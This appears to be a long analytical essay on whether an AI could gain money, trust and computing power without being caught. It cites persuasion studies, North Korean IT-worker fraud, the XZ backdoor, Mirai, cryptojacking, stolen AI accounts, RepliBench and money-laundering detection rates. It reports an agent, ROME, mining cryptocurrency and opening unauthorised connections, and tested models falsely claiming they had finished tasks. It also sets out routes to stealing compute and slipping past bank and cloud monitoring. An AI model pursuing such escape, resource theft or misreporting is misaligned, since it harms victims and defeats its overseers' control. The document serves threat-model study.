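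An agent needs very little situated knowledge to write blog posts, and a post that nobody reads does it no harm, so mistakes seem to matter little. But anyone can write them, so competition from other agents could quickly wipe out any profit. The income also came through a platform that could stop paying at any time. One good week is therefore weak evidence that an agent could support itself this way for a year.

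None of the real businesses described above has been shown to earn enough to cover the costs of its model, human help and other expenses. Project Vend came closest, because its later models usually sold goods for more than the goods cost. But in its account, Anthropic doesn't compare those profits with the cost of running the models, and people did the physical work. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods was still limited, and the trials later that year have not changed this.

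### Ability and income in freelance work

Freelance work removes some of these difficulties, because the client already knows what they want and has set aside money for it. SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI published in early 2025, used more than 1,400 real freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total. The best model tested completed jobs worth a little over $400,000. The Remote Labor Index, also from 2025, covers a wider range of projects, including animation, game development and architecture. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% for one of the best agents of the time, whose work often fell short of professional standards.

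Both results are more than a year old and probably understate what current agents can do, at least in software. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that time horizons had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

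At $50 an hour, a 27-hour freelance job would pay $1,350. An agent that finished half of such jobs and received nothing for the rest would earn an average of $675 per job attempted. That would cover much more computing power than 10 cents for a blog post would. For software work at least, lack of skill no longer seems to be what keeps an agent from earning a living.

The calculation assumes that clients keep hiring the agent. METR gives its models tasks, but a freelancer has to win each job from a client who can choose among many others. Unlike a spammer, a freelancer is also judged on past failures, because later clients read the reviews. An agent that let down half its first ten clients could have five bad reviews before it had earned much. It could improve its record by taking shorter jobs that it almost always completes, but those pay less and attract more competition. It would also need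 a first client willing to hire it without a record.

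## How much must one know to gain people's trust?

The simplest kind of trust is a willingness to go along with what someone asks, as when a client hires a freelancer who has no reviews. Winning it takes mostly general knowledge: how to write clearly, what people tend to care about, and enough facts to sound convincing. An organisation requires more before it gives someone a job or a password. Applicants need the skills for the work, which are general too, but they also need an identity that passes a check and some idea of how that employer checks. People also come to trust someone who has done good work for years. A newcomer can start building that trust with skill alone, because colleagues supply the local knowledge as they explain what they want.

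### What a stranger will do after one conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive AI models and people were in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted in writing for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved the ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI moved them.

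| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who had practised against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have won because it wrote so much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited one version to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. That version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so the AI needed plenty of general knowledge, but not all of it had to be right.

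In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than people who had chatted about something else. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers, from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, gave about 7p more.

These were small sums that the participants had only just received. The participants were also paid to take part, so the AI never had to get a busy person's attention. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations, and after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

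Other research found weaker results for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, although results depended heavily on the model and the setting. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites a test of 15 models at selling. In Chinese, the best matched junior to mid-level human salespeople but not experts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most persuasion experiments have asked Americans and Britons about public policy. They are a weak guide to how an AI would do with, say, a landlord in Lagos.

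### Whether it helps to know the person

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people held short online debates against a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between people, though the true figure could be from 26% to 161%. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on 820 of these participants, found that the odds were 21% higher when GPT-4 had no personal details, a difference that could have been due to chance.

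A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that such personal details hardly matter and that facts about the subject help more. In the study, 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. A model simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points. Personal information added 0.43 points on average, while an instruction to use facts and evidence added 2.3, about five times as much.

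An appeal tailored to the wrong person can be less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) describes two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, in which people read short appeals from cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Across the two experiments, appeals by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than appeals by human writers. Matching the appeal to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion raised more than a generic appeal only in the second experiment, 13.7% of the bonus against 11.1%. Appeals meant for a very different reader raised less in the first experiment, and in both experiments readers found the AI's mismatched appeals less persuasive than its generic ones. An AI that knows little about someone would do better to keep its appeal generic than to guess, as the GPT-4 agent did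 when it flattered the wrong student.

All these experiments concern broad facts such as age and politics, and any participant could have granted the request. This resembles the situation of an AI looking for its first client among thousands of people. But if only one person can approve an invoice, the AI has to find out who that person is before it can persuade them.

Trust over several days depends on which mistakes people forgive. In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the 22 participants reported more trust in their AI partner than in their human one and sent it 70–80% of their messages. The AI made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice, and people accepted its apologies. But they had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so they couldn't stop replying after the first odd message.

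People were less forgiving when bad advice cost them money. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that recruited 1,242 people for a quiz with cash rewards. Some quiz takers were pushed towards an answer that might be wrong, either by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or by a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. They went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with people 59.9% of the time. But Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues think quiz takers had noticed that Claude was unreliable. Claude misled people because it was instructed to, but an AI that gave bad advice out of ignorance might lose their confidence in much the same way.

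### How North Korean workers got hired

Employers have more reason than a chat partner to check someone's identity, but North Koreans have been getting past employers' checks for years. The FBI says in a US Justice Department announcement that North Korea has trained and deployed thousands of IT workers to earn money from American companies this way. An FBI official quoted by Fox News says these workers have posed as US citizens and brought their government hundreds of millions of dollars.

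Court cases give smaller but firmer figures. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that reached more than 100 companies, used the stolen identities of at least 80 people and brought in over $5 million, or roughly $50,000 per company. In a smaller case, the Justice Department says at least four companies paid more than $250,000 in about a year. Few employers would pay that much to people who couldn't do the work.

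The Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted* announced charges over another scheme, whose participants allegedly found work at 64 or more companies. SecurityWeek reports that the scheme lasted from about April 2018 to August 2024. Ten of the companies allegedly paid at least $866,000 in total, an average of about $87,000 each.

Programming skill was enough to do the job, but the workers also needed an American identity, an address where an employer could send a laptop, and somewhere to receive their wages. Helpers provided these. One helper, a Ukrainian man, sold stolen identities that North Koreans used to get work at 40 companies. A court sentenced him to five years in prison, according to *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. Other helpers in the United States kept the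 employers' laptops in their homes, which investigators call "laptop farms".

The helpers left ordinary traces, since laptops from several employers sat in one house and the wages had to pass through somebody's account. HSToday's *DOJ Cracks Down on North Korean Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Companies* reports that the authorities searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and seized 29 financial accounts and about 200 computers. If all the computers belonged to employers, each search exposed an average of about seven otherwise unconnected jobs.

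The cases don't show how many workers lost a job over a clumsy answer, or how many were never caught. They do show that a newcomer can be rejected for many jobs, get some and keep going for years, which fits the view that mistakes made from ignorance are survivable in the early steps. But these workers had a government behind them and could pay for knowledge they lacked. Their jobs also gave them access to confidential data, which some copied and used for extortion, according to the Justice Department.

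### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, harmless improvements in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to share control. By June 2022, he was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a new version.

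In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it less than five weeks later, after noticing that logins on computers running a development version of Linux were using a lot of processing power. Gaynor (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, quotes Freund's message explaining how these "odd symptoms" led him to the backdoor. In the same discussion, Bachmeyer (2024) recalls that affected servers took significantly longer to respond, even when someone tried to log in to an account that didn't exist.

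Jia Tan gained control of the project through general skill and patience, but the plan failed after Freund noticed a small delay on his computers. Jia Tan had learned of some problems in time to respond. When a testing tool began reporting errors in early March, Jia Tan published a corrected version within days, but the slowdown remained. Even without Freund, the backdoor might not have worked for long, because programmers on another project were already removing the link to XZ Utils that it relied on, as routine cleanup.

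A mistake would have done Jia Tan much less harm while gaining trust than while using it. If Collin had rejected one of the early improvements, Jia Tan would have lost some work and could have sent another. After the discovery, Jia Tan lost everything at once. The effort took more than two years for a single project, which is slow for a person, but an AI could contribute to hundreds of projects at once. Nobody knows how often that would succeed. The timeline describes this as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software, but any attacks that nobody has noticed are missing from the record.

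A long history of good work is better evidence of skill than of intentions. Suppose one in 1,000 new contributors is a patient attacker, and after two years he is still there along with 50 of the 999 honest ones. The chance that a contributor is the attacker is 0.1% at the start but about 2% after two years of good work, because most of the honest people have left. These figures are invented, but the chance rises whenever attackers have more reason than honest people to stay.

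### When people already rely on an AI

An AI product can gain this sort of confidence without planning to. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week (Hackenburg et al., 2026). Users supply the situated knowledge themselves by explaining what they want and often providing the documents or passwords the task requires. The AIs in Cotra's scenario and *AI 2027* gain most of their trust this way.

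Studies suggest that people can become attached to companion chatbots quickly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier research in which it took about a week of regular use. A new chatbot may also benefit from goodwill toward earlier products for the first few days, before people start to judge it by how it behaves. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion at first saw an unfamiliar one much as they saw their own, but by the second week their views of the two had diverged on 16 of 22 measures.

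People judge an AI on more than its competence. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that both competence and warmth made people feel closer to an AI, and that going from the least to the most warmth had nearly twice the effect of going from the least to the most competence. But people who feel close to an AI don't necessarily do what it asks. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

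An AI inside a popular product may need no knowledge beyond what its job requires to gain people's trust. But that trust covers only the job, and the developer can often see what the AI does and can withdraw its access. If the AI began to use its position for something else, it would be in a similar situation to Jia Tan in February 2024, who had built up years of goodwill but could not know who would notice that the backdoor slowed logins.

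### Whether text alone can win loyalty

The models that beat professional fundraisers were general-purpose systems instructed on which kind of argument to use, and they didn't need years of experience in the world to learn social skills. The critic who cited Napoleon in 2022 had asked how an AI would learn to handle people at all, a doubt that now looks weak. The critic also doubted that an AI could inspire loyalty like Napoleon's through text or video.

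The doubt about loyalty has held up better. A single conversation shifted people's views by 13 points, but nearly all of that shift disappeared within months. XZ Utils is stronger evidence for the power of text, since Jia Tan apparently won control of the project through emails and code alone. But Collin trusted only a colleague's work, and that trust ended when he learned what the work was for. Napoleon's soldiers, by contrast, went back to him after he had lost a war and gone into exile. No experiment has tested whether anyone would stand by an AI after it was exposed. The participants in Gressel and colleagues' study had grown fond of their AI, but they had known it for only a week.

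Few early steps require that much devotion. Devotion matters most when an AI depends on a few people who know too much, like the front man the critic warned about. In the North Korean scheme that allegedly involved 64 companies, for example, SecurityWeek reports that all three helpers were arrested but neither North Korean was. An AI that lost its helpers would have to find new ones before it could take another job that needed an address.

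## How much must one know to obtain computing power?

Criminals have taken computing power for years by secretly using other people's machines. They don't need to win anyone's trust, and they usually know nothing about the owners. An AI that could do the same would not need the employers or helpers that the North Korean workers relied on. Researchers have measured how many machines these criminals control, how long they keep them and what they earn, which gives a fair idea of how little one can know and still obtain computing power. But most of the criminals wanted the machines for much simpler tasks than running a large AI model, so the machines may not be the kind an AI needs.

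### Hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) tracks one of the largest botnets over seven months. Mirai began to spread on August 1, 2016, and infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. It held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Most of the devices the researchers could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers.

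The people behind Mirai did not know whose cameras they were taking over. They only had to know that many owners never change the password a device comes with, which is general knowledge. A failed attempt took them almost no effort, and the device's owner was unlikely to notice it.

Their losses, however, tended to come in large groups. Telefónica Colombia's network lost 98.5% of its infected devices between September and February, and Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some network operators had taken action. The November peak came from a flaw in certain routers. Because these routers shared the same flaw, one repair could remove thousands of them, and the peak faded after the German company Deutsche Telekom repaired the ones its customers used.

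A mistake also exposed one operator, Daniel Kaye. He wanted to add Deutsche Telekom's routers to his botnet quietly, but his version of Mirai was faulty and 900,000 of them stopped working, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Police arrested him three months later. A Liberian internet company had paid him $10,000 to attack a competitor, or about $16 for each of the 616 attacks. Mirai's original creators pleaded guilty too, after a journalist had spent hundreds of hours identifying them. Mirai could survive millions of failed attempts on single devices, but a failure that cut off 900,000 households was certain to bring an investigation.

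### What illicit mining earns

Other criminals use infected machines to mine cryptocurrency. Mining computers earn new coins by competing to solve puzzles that keep the currency's records secure. The criminal gets the coins, while the machines' owners pay for the electricity.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, traced payments to 2,235 criminal campaigns that mined Monero, the currency these criminals used most. Together the campaigns earned at least $58 million, if the criminals sold their coins as soon as they received them. The ten largest earned $38 million of this, including $20 million earned by a single campaign. The others earned an average of about $9,000 each.

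Beginners needed little skill because underground forums sold mining software for an average of $35. Keeping a campaign going was harder. Monero changed its mining method in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019, and miners had to update their software each time or stop earning.

| Coins mined | Campaigns | Lasted less than a year | Active after April 2018 | Active after October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
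| Under 100 | 2,013 | 69.6% | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 11.0% | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 1.9% | 49.1% | 18.9% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Only 3.5% of all campaigns were active after the third change, although the study ended a month later and some criminals may still have been updating their software. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil attribute most of the closures to these changes. If they are right, most of these criminals lost their income because they didn't keep up with public news about the currency they were mining. This fits the view that an AI can start with little knowledge if it keeps learning.

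The table can't show how much keeping up contributed to the big campaigns' success, because longer campaigns also have more time to earn. Seven of the 15 largest started in 2014. The figures also leave out undetected criminals.

### Stolen cloud and AI accounts

Cloud companies rent out data-centre computers, which are far more powerful than a camera or a home router. In 2021, Charles Parks used more than $3.5 million worth of cloud computing without paying for it, and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. When the two companies he was cheating asked about his unusual activity and unpaid bills, he put them off. He told one that he was building an online training business for 10,000 students. The scheme lasted about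 eight months, and a court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

Parks needed a plausible story about a business but hardly any knowledge of the particular companies. Mining was a wasteful way to use the computing he took, since it earned him less than 29 cents for every dollar's worth. An AI that ran itself on such machines would get the full benefit of the computing.

Cloud companies can catch thieves much faster than that. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes thieves who used stolen logins to get into customers' accounts from November 2, 2025, and were mining cryptocurrency within ten minutes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, discovered the campaign when its engineers saw similar behaviour in several accounts, which suggests that an AI relying on many similar attempts would also risk detection. AWS sells the monitoring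 service that it credits with the discovery, and it doesn't report how long the miners ran or what they earned, so its account is weak evidence of how quickly such thefts usually end.

The easiest ways to steal computing power may be disappearing. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that weak or missing login details accounted for 47.1% of the break-ins it recorded in the first half of 2025 but only 27.2% in the second half. The share caused by flaws in customers' software rose from 2.9% to 44.5%. In one case, criminals were using a flaw to install cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of its publication. A thief who relies on such flaws needs recent knowledge, but that knowledge is public and applies to anyone who uses the software. An AI that reads quickly could get it, as could the AI's rivals.

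Thieves also steal access to AI models, which companies sell by the amount used. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), citing Google's findings, reports that some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a day, and some reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports victims in finance, retail, technology and transport, so the thieves don't seem to have needed knowledge of any one industry.

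Two victims' accounts show how much detection time can vary. A small software firm that normally spent $180 a month was charged $82,314 in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The victim in *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* reported that a thief spent about $6,000 in 40 minutes on a project that had been idle for months. Google's automated systems suspended the project soon afterwards.

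Catching the people responsible takes longer. Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was misusing its customers' AI accounts, and sued ten people that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that the group resold the access to other criminals. David mentions a service, which Google believes runs on stolen accounts, that offers unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month. An AI could therefore buy stolen access without knowing how to steal it.

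But a stolen AI account only lets its user send requests to a model that the provider runs. An agent built on that model could use the account to keep working, though the provider could close the account at any moment. An AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control would need machines where it could install the copy.

### The memory a large model needs

Mining splits into small jobs that machines can do separately, so a miner who loses half his machines can keep running the other half. But all the parts of a large AI model have to work together to produce each word.

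A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that it learned in training. Suppose it has a trillion of them and stores each in 4 bits, which is a heavily compressed form. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the parameters alone take up

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 / 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes, or 500 GB.

A common type of data-centre chip has 80 GB of memory. The 500 GB model therefore needs at least seven of these chips, and more in practice, because it also needs memory for the text it is processing. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word. This reduces calculation but not the memory needed, because the model may use different parameters for the next word.

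If 600,000 Mirai devices each had 128 MB of memory to spare, together they could have stored about 150 copies of this model. But each copy would be spread over some 3,900 cameras and routers in people's homes, and each device would have to finish its part before the next could start. If passing the result along took a twentieth of a second each time, the model would need more than three minutes to produce each word, and over five hours to write a 100-word email.

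A large model split across 3,900 infected devices would probably never finish writing an email, because every device would have to keep running. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of dropping out in any hour, the chance that all 3,900 lasted an hour would be about 2%. The real chance might well be lower, since the Mirai malware disappeared from a device whenever somebody restarted it. Infected cameras and routers are therefore useless for running a large model, however many an AI controls.

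Stolen cloud accounts come much closer to what an AI needs. The thieves in the AWS case tried to start servers with AI chips as well as ordinary ones. But an AI would have to copy itself to a server before it could run there, and copying 500 GB over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 67 minutes. If the provider suspended the account after 40 minutes, the AI would get nothing from it, whereas the miners were earning within ten minutes. If the account lasted two days, the delay would hardly matter.

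### What smaller models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters. Many of these models are small enough for ordinary computers.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven 80 GB chips |
| 400 billion | 200 GB | Three 80 GB chips |
| 100 billion | 50 GB | One 80 GB chip |
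| 30 billion | 15 GB | A good gaming computer |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | Many laptops |

When a whole model fits on one machine, running many copies becomes much more like cryptocurrency mining, because each copy can work alone and losing one machine doesn't stop the others. A botnet of home computers could then supply useful computing power, though a botnet of cameras still couldn't.

Small models are also good enough for some of the early steps, as the personal emails in the German university's phishing test showed. A large AI could leave those steps to small models and keep its expensive chips for planning, much as Sable uses a smaller version of itself for freelance jobs.

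However, a large model can't move onto a laptop just because a smaller model fits there. It would have to use somebody else's small model or train one of its own, and either might have different goals from the large model's. A small model also tends to know less and make worse decisions, so an AI that spread this way would gain machines that are easy to find but make more of the mistakes that critics expect to expose it.

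### Stealing, renting or staying put

If an AI has money, renting computing power is simpler than stealing it. If a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight of them costs $576 a day, or about $17,300 a month. The $9,000 from an average small mining campaign would pay for this server for about 16 days. In the earlier freelance example, an agent earned an average of $675 per job attempted, so it would have to attempt about 26 jobs a month to cover the rent. A server can work on several jobs at once, so this is possible if the agent can find enough clients.

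At the same price, the $3.5 million worth of computing that Parks took equals about 25 such servers for eight months, which is a lot for one man with an invented training company. But he used his own companies and bank accounts, which helped him profit and also made him easier to trace.

An AI that steals computing power also has to keep finding new machines. If a stolen account lasts two days, the AI needs about 183 of them to keep one copy running for a year. If each theft has a 1% chance of leading investigators to the AI, it has only about a 16% chance of avoiding them all year. An AI that rents a server can stay on it for as long as it pays. But it needs a way to pay and often an identity, which is why renting is among the skills covered by RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves.

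An AI inside its developer's data centre doesn't have to move 500 GB anywhere or persuade a stranger to rent it a server, since the developer has already installed it on suitable chips and pays for them. It only has to divert some of those chips' computing power to its own purposes.

### The agent that mined on its developer's machines

An AI may need to know little to divert computing power, as the agent ROME shows. ROME, developed by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, set off a firewall alarm by mining cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* reports that the firewall also detected attempts to reach other parts of the internal network. The developers later found that the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

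The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, which gave the team many alerts to trace. The team might have kept treating a single violation as an ordinary security problem. As in the AWS case, repetition made the behaviour easier to recognise.

The team writes that the mining raised its costs and exposed it to legal risk, but does not say how much computing power the agent took, how long it mined or whether it earned anything. The team also tightened the agent's restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

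Nobody has fully explained why the agent did it. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* stresses that the agent did not consciously decide to go rogue. Nothing in the team's account suggests the agent had plans for the money. The incident is therefore weak evidence that AIs will gather resources for later use, though it is good evidence that an AI can divert computing power without knowing anything about the outside world.

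The AI researcher David Krueger complains in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) that AI developers have no duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate them. The team did report this incident, in a long technical paper in December 2025, but the press didn't cover it until March 2026.

To keep the computing power, the agent would have needed to know which traffic the firewall checked and who read the alerts. An AI would not find such details of one company's security in public text. It might find them in the company's internal documents, if it had access, or work them out by watching which of its actions got a response. ROME seems to have done neither, and it kept setting off the same firewall.

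## Do identity checks and fraud detection expose ignorance early?

Banks monitor their customers for unusual behaviour, much as the firewall monitored ROME. An AI that wanted to keep money or rent a server would face such checks early, when it knew least. If the critics are right that ignorance exposes an AI early, these checks should be the most likely place for it to happen.

### What the checks look for

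To meet the KYC rules, a bank usually asks new customers for their name, address and date of birth, an official document, and the purpose of the account. Exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money have similar duties in the United States and many other countries.

The identity check reveals little about how much a customer knows, because even a well-informed AI has no legal identity. Ignorance matters more when the bank asks what the account is for, because the bank will judge later payments against the answer.

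According to FinCEN's review of the 2025 financial year, US banks must report to this Treasury office any transactions that total $5,000 or more if they suspect a crime or an attempt to get around the reporting rules. They must also report payments of that size that are out of character for the customer if they can find no reasonable explanation.

Suppose an AI runs an honest translation business through an account somebody opened for it. It tells the bank to expect about $500 a month, but in the second month it takes in $9,000 and spends nearly all of it on servers. This is legal, but it doesn't match what the AI told the bank, so the bank asks why. An experienced translator could easily explain a busy month. An AI that had misjudged its market so badly might also misjudge what a bank employee would believe.

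The AI might never learn that its answer had failed. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity, so a mistake may have no visible effect for months and then lead to a closed account. This makes the step less forgiving, because the AI may not find out about a mistake in time to correct it.

Cloud companies usually ask for less identification than banks do. Many require only contact details and a means of payment, so they rely partly on the identity check the customer's bank has already done. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers train powerful AI models. Such a rule would make the identity checks for renting a server more like those for opening a bank account.

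| Check | What the company looks at | How ignorance could show |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or exchange sign-up | Identity and the purpose of the account | An implausible description of the business |
| Payment monitoring | Amounts, timing and who is on the other side | Payments that don't fit that description |
| Follow-up questions | Whether the customer can explain a payment | An answer that nobody in that trade would give |
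| Cloud sign-up | Contact details and means of payment | Hardly at all |
| Cloud monitoring | Sudden heavy use, unpaid bills and signs of misuse | Use that doesn't fit the stated business |

### How AI agents did in tests

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents on a simple version of an identity check. Its paper *RepliBench* lists four abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet: getting hold of its own parameters, installing itself on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping control of the machines it has. The 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, use simulated versions of outside services where possible.

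The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when it attempted only the hardest versions. These scores generously count a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of its tries has a 52% chance of solving it. This is reasonable for tasks an AI can repeat freely, but the success rate on a single try matters more for identity checks and fraud detection, where the first failure may bring scrutiny.

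The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency payments, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But the models failed the identity check completely. AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers to using ordinary financial services without human helpers. Some failures in other tasks came from unwillingness, because models occasionally refused a task or falsely said they had finished it.

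These results are out of date. AISI expected models to improve substantially at the identity check because more capable image generators had come out since the test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that several abilities needed for self-replication were improving, but only in controlled and simplified settings. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* lists passing identity checks among the tasks models were getting better at.

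Passing a simulated identity check, such as the one in RepliBench, does not show that a model could keep a bank account. The simulation ends with the check, but a bank keeps comparing the customer's payments with what the customer told it. That later comparison is the part that depends on situated knowledge, and RepliBench was not designed to measure it.

### How much criminal money gets through

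Authorities are very bad at catching criminal payments, judging by the money they recover. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a United Nations study, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) estimated that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder in 2009. Authorities worldwide seized or froze much less than 1% of laundered money, probably around 0.2%.

European figures are a little higher. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) found that authorities provisionally seized or froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014, and finally confiscated 1.1%. According to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*, the confiscation rate was still below 2% in January 2026, when organised crime was earning at least €139 billion a year in the EU.

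Pol (2020) calculated in *Anti-money laundering* that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes him as saying that authorities intercept about $3 billion out of $3 trillion a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

All these rates depend on guesses about how much criminals earn. Europol warns that many such guesses are "mythical numbers", and Pol admits that the data are too poor for definite conclusions. But even if the true worldwide rate were ten times the UN estimate, criminals would keep 98% of the money they launder.

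*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering is becoming harder or more expensive. Banks are part of the reason. According to a summary of the review, *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), almost every large American and western European bank has paid fines for breaking the rules, and many of the violations involved the board of directors. Launderers are often profitable customers, and the fines don't seem to have hurt banks' share prices. This record makes it less far-fetched that a bank would stay silent for profit, as the one in the forum story does.

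Low seizure rates would seem to favour an ill-informed AI, but they mostly describe experienced criminals, who move most of the money. Suppose beginners move one criminal dollar in 500 and lose half of what they move, while everyone else loses one dollar in 1,000. The overall rate is then

(1/500 × 50%) + (499/500 × 0.1%) ≈ 0.2%,

which matches the UN estimate even though beginners do terribly. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate for beginners. An AI could also fail without anyone seizing anything, because a bank that turns it away or closes its account has stopped it just as effectively.

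Authorities recover far more when a victim complains quickly. In the 2025 financial year, FinCEN's programme for recovering stolen money received reports of $362.6 million in losses, and its partners froze half of that amount. The programme made only 392 referrals that year, so these may have been unusually promising cases. Still, the contrast suggests that victims' reports would threaten an AI living on fraud more than a bank's routine monitoring would, though an AI that earned its money honestly would have no victims to report it.

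### Why payment is a bottleneck

Spammers can reach millions of people, but they need a bank to process the payments. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller who loses a bank can't easily find another that is willing to deal with him, whereas a new botnet can replace thousands of lost machines in a day.

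In *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2012) describe a similar bottleneck in online bank theft. Banks can reverse most transfers once they learn of a theft, so thieves depend on money mules, people who pass stolen money on through their own accounts and usually bear the loss when the bank takes it back. Florêncio and Herley argue that thieves have far more stolen passwords than they can use because they can't find enough mules.

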